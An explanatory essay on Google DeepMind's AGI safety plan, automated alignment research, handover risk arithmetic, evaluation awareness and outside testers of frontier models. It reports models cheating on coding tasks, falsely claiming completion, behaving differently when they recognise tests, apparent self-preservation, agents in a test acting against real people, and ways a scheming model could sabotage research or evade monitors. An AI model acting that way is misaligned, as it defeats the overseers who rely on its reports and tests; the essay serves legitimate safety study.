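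The plan has two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model well using amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's name for scalable oversight. For example, two copies of a model might each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. Developers would then train the model on the judge's decisions, paying particular attention to cases where it might otherwise behave badly.

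Developers design the second line of defence on the assumption that the first has failed. They treat the model like an employee who may be working against the company, so they limit what it can access and monitor what it does. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one.

Developers can add most of these measures to the way they already train and run models, so the measures could be ready at short notice. The plan leaves out slower research that might eventually make AI safer, such as work on formal proofs.

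### The evidence dilemma

Shah and colleagues think it is reasonable to handle most risks from a new technology by releasing it in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. This doesn't work for severe harm, which they define as harm great enough to significantly damage humanity. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by theory, because they could not set off a bomb to find out.

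But researchers who act on little evidence may spend years on a safeguard that turns out to be impractical or unnecessary, or that does more harm than good. Developers face this evidence dilemma because they have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence about the capabilities that would cause them.

Google DeepMind is working now on risks that foreseeable improvements to AI could make real. For risks that depend on capabilities beyond those improvements, it waits for more evidence, which might show that the worry was unfounded or make a solution easier to design. For example, the plan covers AI systems that do AI research in much the same way as people, but defers the risks from a system that edits its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

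Deferring a risk is safe only if the company notices the danger coming and has time to respond. So Google DeepMind has to assume that capabilities will not jump too far at once, and that safety research will speed up along with capabilities research.

### Five assumptions about how AGI will develop

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
| --- | --- |
| Developers will keep using today's general methods, which rely on learning and search with ever more compute and data | Design safety measures for these methods |
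| AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level | Use AI to help oversee AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be soon | Have measures ready to use |
| Progress may accelerate as AI automates research | Use AI to accelerate safety research too |
| General capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort | Test the measures as capabilities rise, and plan only a few steps ahead |

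The first assumption could fail in two ways. If today's methods stopped producing progress, the plan would become less useful but also less necessary. If a new method replaced them, many of the planned safeguards might no longer be appropriate, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider the approach.

Results in games support the assumption that AI progress will not stop at human level. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest any person had reached was 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. Chess is a narrow task, but Shah and colleagues found no principled argument that more general systems would stop improving at human level.

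### Why automation is not the main aim

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher first and use it to solve the harder problems. Shah and colleagues agree that developers should automate alignment research when they can, but they see automation as a way to speed up the research, not as its primary aim.

This fits the aim of having safety measures that work at any time. A plan built around an automated researcher offers little protection until that researcher exists, whereas a better monitor can protect against whatever model the company has now. Developers would also need to align and oversee the automated researcher, and could use the same methods as for any other capable system.

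Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety, because people could not otherwise keep up. AI would first assist researchers and then take over increasingly complex tasks. Shah and colleagues expect this transition to be a time of elevated risk, when people have to make decisions quickly and need efficient ways to check AI's research. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind would hand this work over to AI, but it aims to have working safeguards before then.

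### How fast automated research could accelerate

To show how automated research could feed on itself, Shah and colleagues use a simple model from economics:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much it can do with a given amount of compute, and I is the research effort that goes into improving it. The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency grows, as a proportion of its current level. λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress, β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and θ is a constant.

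Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of compute, c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so I = cA. The equation then becomes

dA/dt = θc^λA^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Progress accelerates if r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is greater than 1, because each improvement then produces enough extra research to make the next one come sooner. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows down.

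The simplest case is β = 1, which makes γ equal to r. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Erdil and colleagues (2024), whose estimates the paper uses, put r at 0.83 for computer chess, so each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last (2^0.17 ≈ 1.12). If r were 1.2, each would take about 13% less time (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87).

These differences add up. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months. If the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, the model gives these times:

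| | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth doubling | 12.8 months | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 23.1 months | 8 months | 2.3 months |
| All ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times | 12 years | 6.7 years | 3.9 years |

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 62 months. That can't happen, so something the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then.

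Shah and colleagues warn that the model is highly simplified. It assumes that progress depends only on intellectual work, but researchers also need compute for experiments, so the model may predict too much growth. It also holds the stock of compute fixed, although companies will probably keep buying chips, which may make it predict too little growth.

The value of r is also very uncertain. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above 1 would not be surprising. In four other areas of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too weak to rule out a value below 1. None of these estimates directly measures research on today's leading AI models. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

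### Smooth progress in a shrinking amount of time

Google DeepMind's plan assumes approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities rise smoothly with compute, data and research effort. If this holds, the next model will not be too different from one that researchers have already studied. They can then test the plan as they go, finding which safeguards are starting to fail and fixing them before moving on. Their method needs to work only for the next few steps in capability, not for arbitrarily powerful AI.

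Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, but there are three kinds that would break the plan:

- Jumps that are too large. A model might go from being unable to carry out a complex sabotage plan to doing it reliably, with no intermediate version for researchers to study.
- Jumps that are too frequent. A company can launch a crash programme to deal with an occasional surprise, but it can't afford to do so constantly.
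- Jumps that are too general. If only a model's hacking improves suddenly, its poor planning may still limit the damage, but a jump in everything at once would remove such limits.

The assumption sets no limit on how much capabilities can rise in a month. If automated researchers do a year's worth of research in a few weeks, a year's worth of progress in those weeks still counts as smooth, because the research effort rose too.

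Smooth progress can therefore still leave too little time for testing. Suppose researchers need three months of tests after each doubling of efficiency. If the first doubling takes eight months and r = 1.2, they have enough time for the first eight doublings, but the ninth takes only 2.6 months, even though it is no larger a step than the others.

Shah and colleagues say AI must speed up the testing too, so that the amount of analysis keeps pace with the change in capabilities. This helps with tests that AI can run, but other work, such as the staff interviews for Anthropic's first risk report, may not speed up as much.

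### The evidence for continuity

Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve. Shah and colleagues reason that progress on one part of a problem usually leaves other parts as bottlenecks. They cite a search of the history of technology that found several jumps, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded that the chance of such a jump in AI was relatively low.

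Average scores across many AI tests also tend to rise predictably, though not precisely. The paper cites Owen (2024), who predicted these averages across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. With a forecast of 50%, the actual score could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 70%, which is a big difference if the score measures a dangerous ability.

Individual abilities are harder to predict. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step, and in the two they describe, that step was a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute. Smaller increases would have given researchers more chances to see the change coming.

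Some jumps may also come from how researchers measure success. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model has to get every one right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to 12% to 82%. Researchers who recorded only finished tasks would see a sudden jump, even though the model's accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

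Shah and colleagues admit that this does not fully support their assumption. Developers often care whether a model can complete the whole task, and they may not think of the smoother measure until after the jump. Similarly, a long sabotage plan may fail almost every time until the model becomes reliable enough at each step, and then usually succeed.

Someone outside the company could also discover a better way to prompt a model or connect it to tools, which would suddenly give models already in use abilities that nobody had tested for.

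Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, accepted the first four assumptions but called the fifth "scary as all hell". A commenter on the post's LessWrong version called it "rather convenient". The commenter believed that the writers of AI companies' safety plans act in good faith, but noted that the plans never seem to recommend anything drastically at odds with racing ahead. The commenter also suspected that a company would ignore or change any plan that got in the way of building more capable AI.

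The assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly is convenient, but the evidence for it is reasonably good. It is less clear that smooth progress will give researchers enough warning, because they also have to measure the right abilities and finish testing before the next step.

### Why a contained model cannot align its successor

Shah and colleagues think that if anyone builds superintelligence, automated researchers may already have made human ones obsolete by then. They therefore see bootstrapping, in which aligned AI systems align their successors, as a key part of long-term safety, and expect these systems to do it better than people could.

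Only the first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this possible, because an aligned model would try its best to align its successor. The second line of defence only stops a misaligned model from causing severe harm. It doesn't give the model a reason to do good research.

A monitor might stop a model from copying itself to an outside server, because the company knows roughly what that would look like. But if the model withholds a good idea for aligning its successor, the monitor may have nothing to detect. The model could also sabotage the research in ways that are hard to catch, because the work is new and people may struggle to verify it.

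A contained model could still help with some alignment research. Developers could keep any method that worked on a hidden benchmark, as in Anthropic's August study, without trusting the agent that proposed it. Judging results without that trust is much harder for open-ended research with no reliable score, such as deciding what a successor's safety tests should measure.

A company therefore needs stronger evidence to use a model for bootstrapping than to use it safely with restrictions and monitoring. Even with a complete argument of the kind Grosse sketches for those measures, the company would not know whether it could rely on the model's alignment research.

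### What the plan put off, as of December 2026

One risk that Shah and colleagues deferred is goal drift. A model might learn so much while working on a task that its understanding of the world changes, and its goals change as a result. Its earlier safety training might then no longer apply. The plan does cover a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, where a model appears to have the right goal until a new situation reveals that it is pursuing a different one.

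In 2025 Shah and colleagues thought that models were far too weak at learning during a task for goal drift to be an immediate concern. That argument is weaker now that the agents in Anthropic's April study have built on one another's results for days and kept finding new ways to cheat. These results don't show that the agents' goals changed, but they are a reason to reassess the risk. Shah and colleagues wanted developers to keep monitoring this kind of learning so that they would notice when goal drift became more plausible.

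Deferring safety work on superintelligence has been easier to justify, because nobody has built it and its abilities are still hard to predict. But postponing the work means doing more of it when AI research may be moving fastest. If superhuman systems follow automated research as quickly as Bowman thought possible, there might be little time to start work on risks that became clear only then.

The first of the plan's deferred questions to become urgent is how to make AI help safety research more than capabilities research. In 2025, Shah and colleagues expected AI to accelerate both at roughly similar rates for the foreseeable future, because both involve tasks such as writing experiments and creating datasets. They thought safety might need extra investment if AI sped up capabilities research more, but left the details for later.

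AI may help capabilities research more than alignment research. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was for well-specified tasks, which are less typical of alignment research, and Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities. Neither the estimate nor the expectation is a direct measurement of the difference.

The change appears less advanced at Google DeepMind, whose *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The report found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved. This is close to what Shah and colleagues had expected, but Google DeepMind may have less time than its figures suggest if its competitors accelerate first.

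### What had changed by July 2026

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team used to avoid working on the immediate problems of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models, because this work took a lot of effort and seemed to offer little insight into future risks. The team preferred more conceptual methods that might work for superintelligence. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team has changed its approach and is now "fully in the midgame".

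The team now thinks current models are probably similar enough to future AI systems that do research that progress on current models has a good chance of carrying over. Choices made today might also affect how later models turn out. And if powerful AI arrives soon, near-future Gemini models may themselves drive AI research, so the company needs to align those models.

This makes the timing problem easier in one way, because researchers can start testing on real products before those products' successors take over much of the research. For example, the team has studied how different stages of training affect Gemini's safety, and whether training on artificially generated documents can give a model good principles. But the results will be useful for an automated researcher only if it resembles today's Gemini in the ways that matter. The 2025 plan relied on a similar assumption about successive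 models.

Some of the team's methods fit automated research particularly well. One of them rewards a model for each step according to whether an overseer expects it to be useful, not for how the whole project turns out. Leike had suggested something similar for OpenAI's automated researcher. The method removes the incentive to cheat through a series of steps that each look harmless, even if the overseer could not have detected the cheating. But the model also has no incentive to pursue a good plan whose benefits the overseer can't recognise.

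The team has also made progress on debate, a form of amplified oversight in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't tell where the error is. In a newer version of debate, the opponent gives the probability that each claim is true, and the dishonest debater has to say which probability is unreasonable. It can't do this if it has made its own argument too confusing to follow. This result is theoretical so far, and the team had not yet published most of its recent experiments on debate.

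In a study of fact-checking, people did much better when AI provided evidence, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much and become less accurate overall.

### The test that may be too hard to build

Shah and Farquhar write that projects to test a model's alignment are usually important or practical, but not both. AI systems can easily run many automated audits, but it is unclear how much these help prevent the worst outcomes. A test that still worked on a model trying to deceive its testers would be hugely important, but building one looks "very intractable".

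This is a serious problem for the plan's long-term strategy, because Google DeepMind can bootstrap only from an aligned model and doesn't expect to have a test that reliably distinguishes an aligned model from a deceptive one. Better training might make deception less likely, and monitoring might prevent disasters, but neither would show that the model is doing its best on alignment research.

The team has built some more limited tests. One places a model in real situations from its everyday use, which makes the test harder to recognise, and gives the model a chance to commit sabotage that an aligned model almost certainly would not commit. Shah and Farquhar guess that this test would miss a very competent schemer but might catch an early, clumsier one and so provide a warning.

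When a model does something suspicious, the team also investigates why. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the team found that it was responding to ambiguous instructions. Without such checks, researchers could mistake the result of a badly written test for evidence of a dangerous goal.

For now the team relies heavily on models' written reasoning. It argues that a model may not need to write anything down for an easy task, but has to reason in writing to complete a sufficiently difficult one, such as a complicated act of sabotage. A monitor can then read the plan. Shah and Farquhar want models' reasoning to stay fairly transparent for as long as possible, partly so that researchers can learn more about powerful systems in the meantime. They are also preparing other monitors in case reading the reasoning stops working. The weakening of written reasoning that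 the AI Security Institute reported suggests that the team may need these other monitors soon.

### Misalignment testing in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind sets its rules for testing dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in May 2024. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took misalignment out of this exploratory category and combined it with the risks of automated AI research.

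| Level | When a model reaches it | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal use |
| Research acceleration | People have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Assess the remaining risk and support the assessment with a safety case |
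| Research automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Assess the remaining risk and support the assessment with a safety case |

Google DeepMind counts automating machine-learning research as a high-risk internal use. Once a model has reached one of these levels, an internal governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model or uses it for such work. The company brings in outside experts "as needed", so it does not guarantee an independent check. It can continue developing the model without this decision, whereas since August 2026 OpenAI has required evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

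The rule for internal use depends on the company knowing that a model has reached a level. Google DeepMind says it assesses risks throughout development "as appropriate", but the only fixed deadline for a full assessment of a new frontier model is its first release outside the company. Staff could therefore start using the model to automate research before that assessment is due.

Another problem with the research acceleration level is that a model reaches it only after making AI progress much faster. To get an earlier warning, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels and looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. The research automation level is stricter about cost than Anthropic's threshold. A model that could replace all the researchers at three times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

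The company's tests for stealth and situational awareness come from *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, which used them to argue that the Gemini models of the time were very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully. Because this argument relies on the models' inability, it no longer holds once a model passes the tests.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. Under version 3.1, a safety case must inform the decision once a model reaches either of the research levels. The company does not require one at the stealth and situational awareness level, where it expects misalignment risks to begin.

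## Whether AI systems can be trusted to test their successors

All three companies expect AI to do part of the work of testing AI. Anthropic has already had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the environments used to train Opus 4.6, and Google DeepMind expects aligned systems to become better than people at aligning their successors. For this to work, the first system that takes on the job must be aligned well enough, and people must be able to confirm that it is. The system must also do the research in good faith, and its help must grow at least as fast as the difficulty of aligning the next system.

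The less people still do in alignment research, the more it matters whether these claims are true. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a phrase he takes from Leike) for AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He distinguishes this from "hand-off", when people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. A company could have an alignment MVP without hand-off, for instance by letting the AI do the research while people review it and step in when they find a problem. After hand-off, only AI systems would be left to notice an earlier system's mistakes.

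### How well aligned the first system has to be

The first automated researcher may not need perfect values. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI system that takes part in its own alignment and thinks about each change before making it. It could start with just enough genuine care about being aligned, and enough honesty with itself, for its changes to move it further in that direction. But he adds that people would struggle to be confident that a system had started with enough of both.

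Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first capable systems won't be scheming. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of April 2025 were scheming, and if automated researchers arrive soon, developers will probably have trained them in similar ways. Research also may not require what a schemer needs, such as long-term goals and a detailed understanding of its own situation. Alignment research as a whole has a long-term aim, but an AI system could work on a single interpretability experiment without having that aim itself.

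Some people have told Carlsmith that any AI able to do science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. They argue that such a system must plan over long periods and reflect on itself, and that it will eventually ask what it really wants and see people as obstacles. Carlsmith replies that this is a strong prediction about how little science non-scheming systems can do. Anthropic's agents have since found alignment methods that beat human researchers' ideas on benchmarks, and they showed no sign of a coherent hidden goal. This is some evidence against the prediction, but improving a score is only part of science, and the agents' supervisors could have missed a well-hidden goal.

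A system that isn't scheming can still be too unreliable to test its successor. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Some safety questions may also be impossible to answer with the methods available, and an automated researcher would then have to report that it had failed, which these models often don't do.

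### How people could check the first system

People can judge a piece of research by examining it or by considering who produced it and how. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent one that good. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review that catches innocent mistakes may miss deliberately hidden bugs, so the reviewer also needs some reason to trust the programmer.

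Leike's argument that research is easier to check than to produce is mostly about judging the research itself. When reviewers can't do that well, they have to rely more on what they know about the system that produced it. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. For example, researchers could train it on physics problems of difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and use the result to predict its performance on difficulty 3, where they can't check the answers. He acknowledges that this fails if the system is deliberately manipulating the evidence.

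Researchers can't directly measure performance on a task that nobody can score, so Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on similar tasks that can be scored. A non-expert could supervise an AI system on work that an expert can mark, or an agent could attempt a research project whose results appeared after the agent's training data ended. Carlsmith similarly suggests that physicists who don't know string theory use AI to reproduce recent results in that field. Researchers could run experiments like these now. They would learn how well an oversight method works with a system that is trying to help, but they would still need separate evidence that the system is trying to help.

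Carlsmith is more hopeful about experiments than about conceptual work. Scientists have a good record of judging research in physics and biology, where they can test ideas against data or check the mathematics. People have a much worse record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, where they mostly have to rely on thought and argument. A safety case also relies on these to some extent, because someone has to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances, but he doesn't assume it.

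### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base safety decisions partly on such tests. A model too weak to recognise a test will behave naturally, but may reveal little about a stronger model. A model capable enough to run a research programme probably understands its own situation well, including what AI companies' tests look like, and this can help it recognise when it is being tested.

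Models' awareness of being tested has already distorted results, though not always in the same direction. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic steered it to be less aware of tests. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test. Google DeepMind found that Gemini could behave worse when it recognised an evaluation. According to Shah and Farquhar, it treated the exercise as a test of its strategic ability instead of its alignment.

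In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models were doing long tasks as agents and had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Merely telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

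Evaluation awareness can make a model do worse or better in tests than in real use, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. The company may waste time on false alarms if the model does worse in tests, and a model that does better in tests could pass and then cause real harm.

There is tentative evidence of the second problem in one of Anthropic's latest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that tempted it to, but 7% of the time when an extra line in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. A tester who used only the second prompt would have seen about a fifth of the cheating. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. These results don't necessarily conflict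 with OpenAI's, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other artificial environments, but it exploited a flaw in an ordinary benchmark task. peralice ran these experiments in a couple of days and later became less sure of the original interpretation that the model was very paranoid.

Developers can't measure how often a model recognises tests just by counting how often it says it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that tools for examining a model's internals showed that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

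One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond to the same situations. Even public conversations that were two to three years old helped OpenAI predict problems in current use, but they worked least well for technical and agentic misbehaviour, the kinds that matter most in an automated researcher. The method also needs records of similar work, which a company would not have the first time it handed a whole alignment programme to an AI system.

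OpenAI also monitors training and internal use, and runs audits designed to provoke bad behaviour (OpenAI, *How we measure alignment*, 2026). However, in December the UK AI Security Institute concluded that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

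### Whether the system works in good faith

A scheming AI researcher could sabotage its work or withhold its best ideas, and reviewers are less likely to notice the withholding. Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with this. Scheming might not arise in the first systems that can do the research. If it does, developers might detect and prevent it. Or they might get useful work out of a scheming system by checking everything rigorously, pressing it to do its best and blocking other dangerous options, such as copying itself elsewhere. Carlsmith finds the last approach frightening and thinks a developer who seems to need it should first look for another plan. A developer who does use it should aim to learn enough to rule out scheming in later systems. The approach would work better for experiments, which others can check, than for conceptual research.

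Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the system works in good faith, because its work can contain serious errors that neither the AI nor its reviewers notice.

### Honest error, sabotage and bad judgement

The least dangerous failure is an obvious one. If people and AI can't find a way to align the next system and realise this, they can decide not to use it. In each of the following cases, they may think they have succeeded:

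| Cause | Why it is hard to notice | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest error by the AI | Training has removed the mistakes that reviewers recognise, but not the others | Planted errors, and repeating the work with differently trained systems |
| Sabotage by the AI | The AI chooses its errors to get past the reviewers | Limits on access, and checks by systems that people have better reasons to trust |
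| Flawed human judgement | The AI has learned from its reviewers, so it agrees with them | Problems with known answers that the reviewers haven't seen |

Honest errors get harder to find partly because developers train AI systems on people's approval. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors and reviewers notice 80. If training removes only those 80, the research is much better, but reviewers who now find nothing wrong may conclude that no errors are left, when there are still 20.

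An AI system may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it in a file called scheming_test.py, a name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer could easily fix this, but might never check the file name.

Having more copies of the same system review the work doesn't help much against sabotage, because the copies may all share the same goal. Bowkis and colleagues propose a practice exercise in which one team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses AI to look for them. Researchers could then record which kinds of error the second team misses.

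More review by the same people won't correct a mistake they all make. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed their minds. Their error harmed nobody, but alignment researchers might discover a shared mistake by releasing a misaligned system.

Early success could make all three problems worse. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to near-human-level systems might seem fine at first and make people complacent. After coming to trust the systems on work they could check fairly well, people might keep trusting them on work they couldn't.

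### Whether the help keeps up with the difficulty

Carlsmith mainly hopes that AI can run many of the experiments needed to improve oversight. He also takes some comfort from commercial incentives, because companies that want AI to design products or find treatments for cancer will need ways to evaluate that work too. Some of these methods should carry over to alignment. Alignment experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments.

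But the methods may arrive too late, because a company might automate AI research first and turn to biology only after its systems have become much more capable and possibly more dangerous. Alignment is also a young field, with relatively few experts and few examples for training AI systems. Mistakes in alignment can also be more serious, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a badly flawed safety case.

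A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought the disadvantage might be permanent, because companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures, such as revenue from AI, but have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. Bowkis and colleagues add that checking will get harder, because more capable researchers will produce more complicated work and more capable successors will have more ways to misbehave.

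If the help does fall behind, Carlsmith again proposes slowing capabilities research. He considers slowing it extremely important even after AI has taken over alignment research.

### What ten handovers would do to the odds

Suppose AI systems hand the research on to their successors ten times, and each handover has a 95% chance of keeping the next system aligned. The chance that all ten succeed is

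0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Now suppose each system is so much better at alignment research that the risk of failure halves every time, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The chance becomes

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90.

The chance that every handover succeeds would stay above 0.90, however many there were. About half of the total risk would come from the first handover, when people still do most of the checking. But if difficulty grew faster than the help available, and the risk rose by a fifth with each handover, the chance that all ten succeed would be 0.24.

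The result therefore depends heavily on whether the risk rises or falls, and so on whether the help keeps up with the difficulty. Nobody has measured this trend or any of the probabilities. The 95% also has to cover more than alignment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the new system will do research too, people must be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it. If the new system had a 97% chance of being aligned and, in that case, a 98% chance of doing research that people could assess, the combined chance would be about 95%.

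Splitting each handover into two smaller steps would give 20 handovers, so it would help only if it cut the risk of each by more than about half. If the risk of each fell from 5% to 2.5%, the chance that all of them succeed would still be about 0.60. If it fell to 1.25%, the chance would rise to 0.78.

The first calculation assumes that success at one handover doesn't affect the odds at the next. If there is instead a 95% chance that the alignment method works at every step and a 5% chance that it never works, the chance of ten successes is 95%, not 60%. A shared cause of failure can therefore make a long chain of handovers safer than the first calculation suggests.

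A handover is riskier when its tests tend to miss the same misaligned systems. Suppose 40% of new systems would be misaligned without testing, the developer can fix any problem it finds, and each of three tests misses half of the misaligned systems. If the tests fail independently, all three miss a misaligned system one time in eight, and the risk is 0.4 × 0.125 = 5%. If they all miss the same systems, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The chance that ten independent handovers all succeed then falls from 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 to 0.8^10 ≈ 0.11.

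The second kind of dependence is a danger when AI does much of the testing, because copies of one model share training data and ways of reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues add that a new ability could invalidate many results at once. If a system learned to influence its own training, for example, every study based on the assumption that it couldn't would become unreliable. Relying on a few key studies would make such connections easier to trace, but if an agent chose the studies, people would have to trust its choice.

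The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair a failure. If each later handover had an even chance of correcting an earlier mistake, the probability that the final system is aligned would be about 0.91. That would be a large improvement, but a misaligned system would be helping to look for the mistake and might try to hide it.

### Outside testers

Companies could reduce their dependence on their own AI systems by letting outsiders do some of the testing. Governments already do this. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models before release, but outside testing has risks too. After agents in one of its tests acted against real people, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment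 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it was then able to resume most of its testing.

In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare noted that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the government can learn in 30 days.

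More time may not solve the problem if models recognise the tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model in February. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that the model was so aware of being tested that Apollo could not properly evaluate its alignment.

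Testers who work inside a company could learn more because they could see training and everyday use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators ongoing employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he committed Anthropic to this whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow.

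OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, which is the central question for any plan that relies on bootstrapping. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the work will cover training, evaluations and internal use, and will examine whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

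The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. It can see some models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and tests. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. The agreement covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish its results on such models. Those results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

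Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four agreements but argued that, for the same reason, they fell short of Altman's promise.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body of their own, without government oversight. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards could make it harder for a company to accept weak evidence just because its rivals do. But a body run by the companies it judges would have to show that it could reject a model they badly wanted to use.

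| Tester | Access | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Frontier models, for its own tests | Before release |
| US government | Leading models, under a voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before release |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Six weeks |
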